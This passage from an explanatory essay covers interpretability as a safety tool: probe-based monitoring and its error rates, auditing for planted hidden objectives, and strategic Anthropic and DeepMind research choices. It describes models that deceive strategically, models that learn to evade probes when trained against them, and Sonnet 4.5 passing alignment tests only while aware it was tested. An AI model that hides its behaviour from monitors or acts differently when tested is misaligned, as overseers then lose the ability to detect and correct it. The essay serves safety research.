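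Outside evaluators can at least review a developer's interpretation of its own evidence. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

### Probes as alarms

Unlike an audit, which examines a model for a limited time, a monitor checks every conversation. Probes suit monitoring because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations, so a linear probe adds only a dot product. For a model with 70 billion weights and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, the dot product takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model itself. Anthropic considers NLAs, which are far slower, impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

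A probe outputs a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that do. In an invented example, 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms |
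|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95 | about 100,000 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | about 1,000 |

With the low threshold, fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations is actually harmful, even though the probe's accuracy sounds high. With the high threshold, about one in 15 is harmful, but the probe misses 30 harmful conversations. Developers can reduce this trade-off by using the probe as a first filter and passing the conversations it flags to a slower check, such as a language model that reads the whole text.

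Both rates hold only for inputs like those in the test set. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its designers intended. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail on a model that deceived strategically.

Probes built on sparse autoencoder features mostly did not cope better with new kinds of input, although the team had expected them to because a person can read what these probes rely on. One study found that they were better at detecting personal information, but not when the data were only in English.

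Sheshadri and colleagues cite probes that detected when models with a planted trigger were about to misbehave. But researchers had deliberately planted that behaviour, and a company that wants to detect deception in a new model has no confirmed examples to train a probe on. Training can also make a probe less reliable. If developers reward a model for keeping the probe's score low, the model may change how it represents the behaviour instead of stopping it.

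### What researchers should work on

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that interpretability is in a race with AI capabilities. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Asking the model is no substitute, because a deceptive model would deny being deceptive. Amodei expected such a scan within five to ten years but feared that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

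The auditing games suggest that the field is far from this goal, since 15% is not reliable detection and the best results in AuditBench came from prompts. But Amodei's argument that people need such a tool does not depend on the date, and it has become stronger as models do more reasoning that they don't write down.

Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, said in December 2025 that it had been disappointed by the progress of attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair made the results of ablations hard to interpret. The team also criticised itself for spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing what better scores would make possible.

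The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, such as extracting a planted objective, as a proxy for a real safety problem. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. The team says it no longer believes that work with activations is inherently more rigorous than other methods.

Anthropic's team, whose main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, especially monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. The team also continues basic research on how models reason and generalise. In explaining the change, DeepMind's team emphasises how little full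 reverse engineering had achieved, while Anthropic's emphasises how urgently safety work now needs evidence from inside models.

Defenders of more fundamental research object to how this approach measures success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that prompting doesn't, yet has to beat prompting on the same tasks. Under that rule, research survives if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one person adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements.

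DeepMind's team accepts part of the objection, agreeing that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It would also welcome complex methods, including full reverse engineering, if they worked on real tasks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a line of research should continue before it has to produce a testable result. DeepMind's team aims for signs of progress within two weeks, which would have ruled out much basic science. But without any such test, researchers could continue for years with a method that they learn little from, as the team thinks it did for months with sparse autoencoders.

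Some sceptics doubted interpretability from the start. One commenter, who had left it out of the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, calls interpretability's disappointing results entirely foreseeable and blames them on the field's admiration for a few leading figures. This criticism applies better to the slow progress towards complete explanations than to the work on Sonnet 4.5, where a simple operation on activations exposed a failure in a company's safety tests.

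### Finding a problem and ruling one out

An unreliable interpretability method can still help find a problem, because people can often confirm the finding in another way. NLA descriptions gave researchers a clue to why Opus 4.6 was replying in Russian, and the researchers confirmed the cause by finding the faulty training examples. If the descriptions had been wrong, they would have lost some time on the search.

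A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the method is reliable. Suppose a developer thinks that a model has a hidden objective with probability p, and an audit detects such objectives with probability d and never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20% and d is 15%, as in the best result for NLAs without training data, the probability falls only to 17.5%. If d were 90%, it would fall to 2.4%.

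Nobody knows d for a real model. Auditing games measure it for planted behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these may be easier to find than tendencies that emerge gradually in training, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves readable traces. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent has that information. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model, a rate the formula sets to zero.

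Repeating an audit helps less than it seems to if every attempt misses the same problems. None of AuditBench's internal tools helped the agent discover that a model favoured Anthropic's researchers, so running them again would have added little assurance. Combining methods that fail for different reasons is more useful, which is an argument for using internal tools even where prompting works better on average.

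A proof would avoid unknown detection rates, but small unexplained errors made the compact proofs much weaker even for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees that some people want. In the introduction, Robert Wiblin sums up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

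Internal evidence can still show that an apparent guarantee is unreliable. Sonnet 4.5's 0% result on alignment tests looked like proof of good behaviour until researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. An internal scan that finds no problems could mislead in the same way. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.
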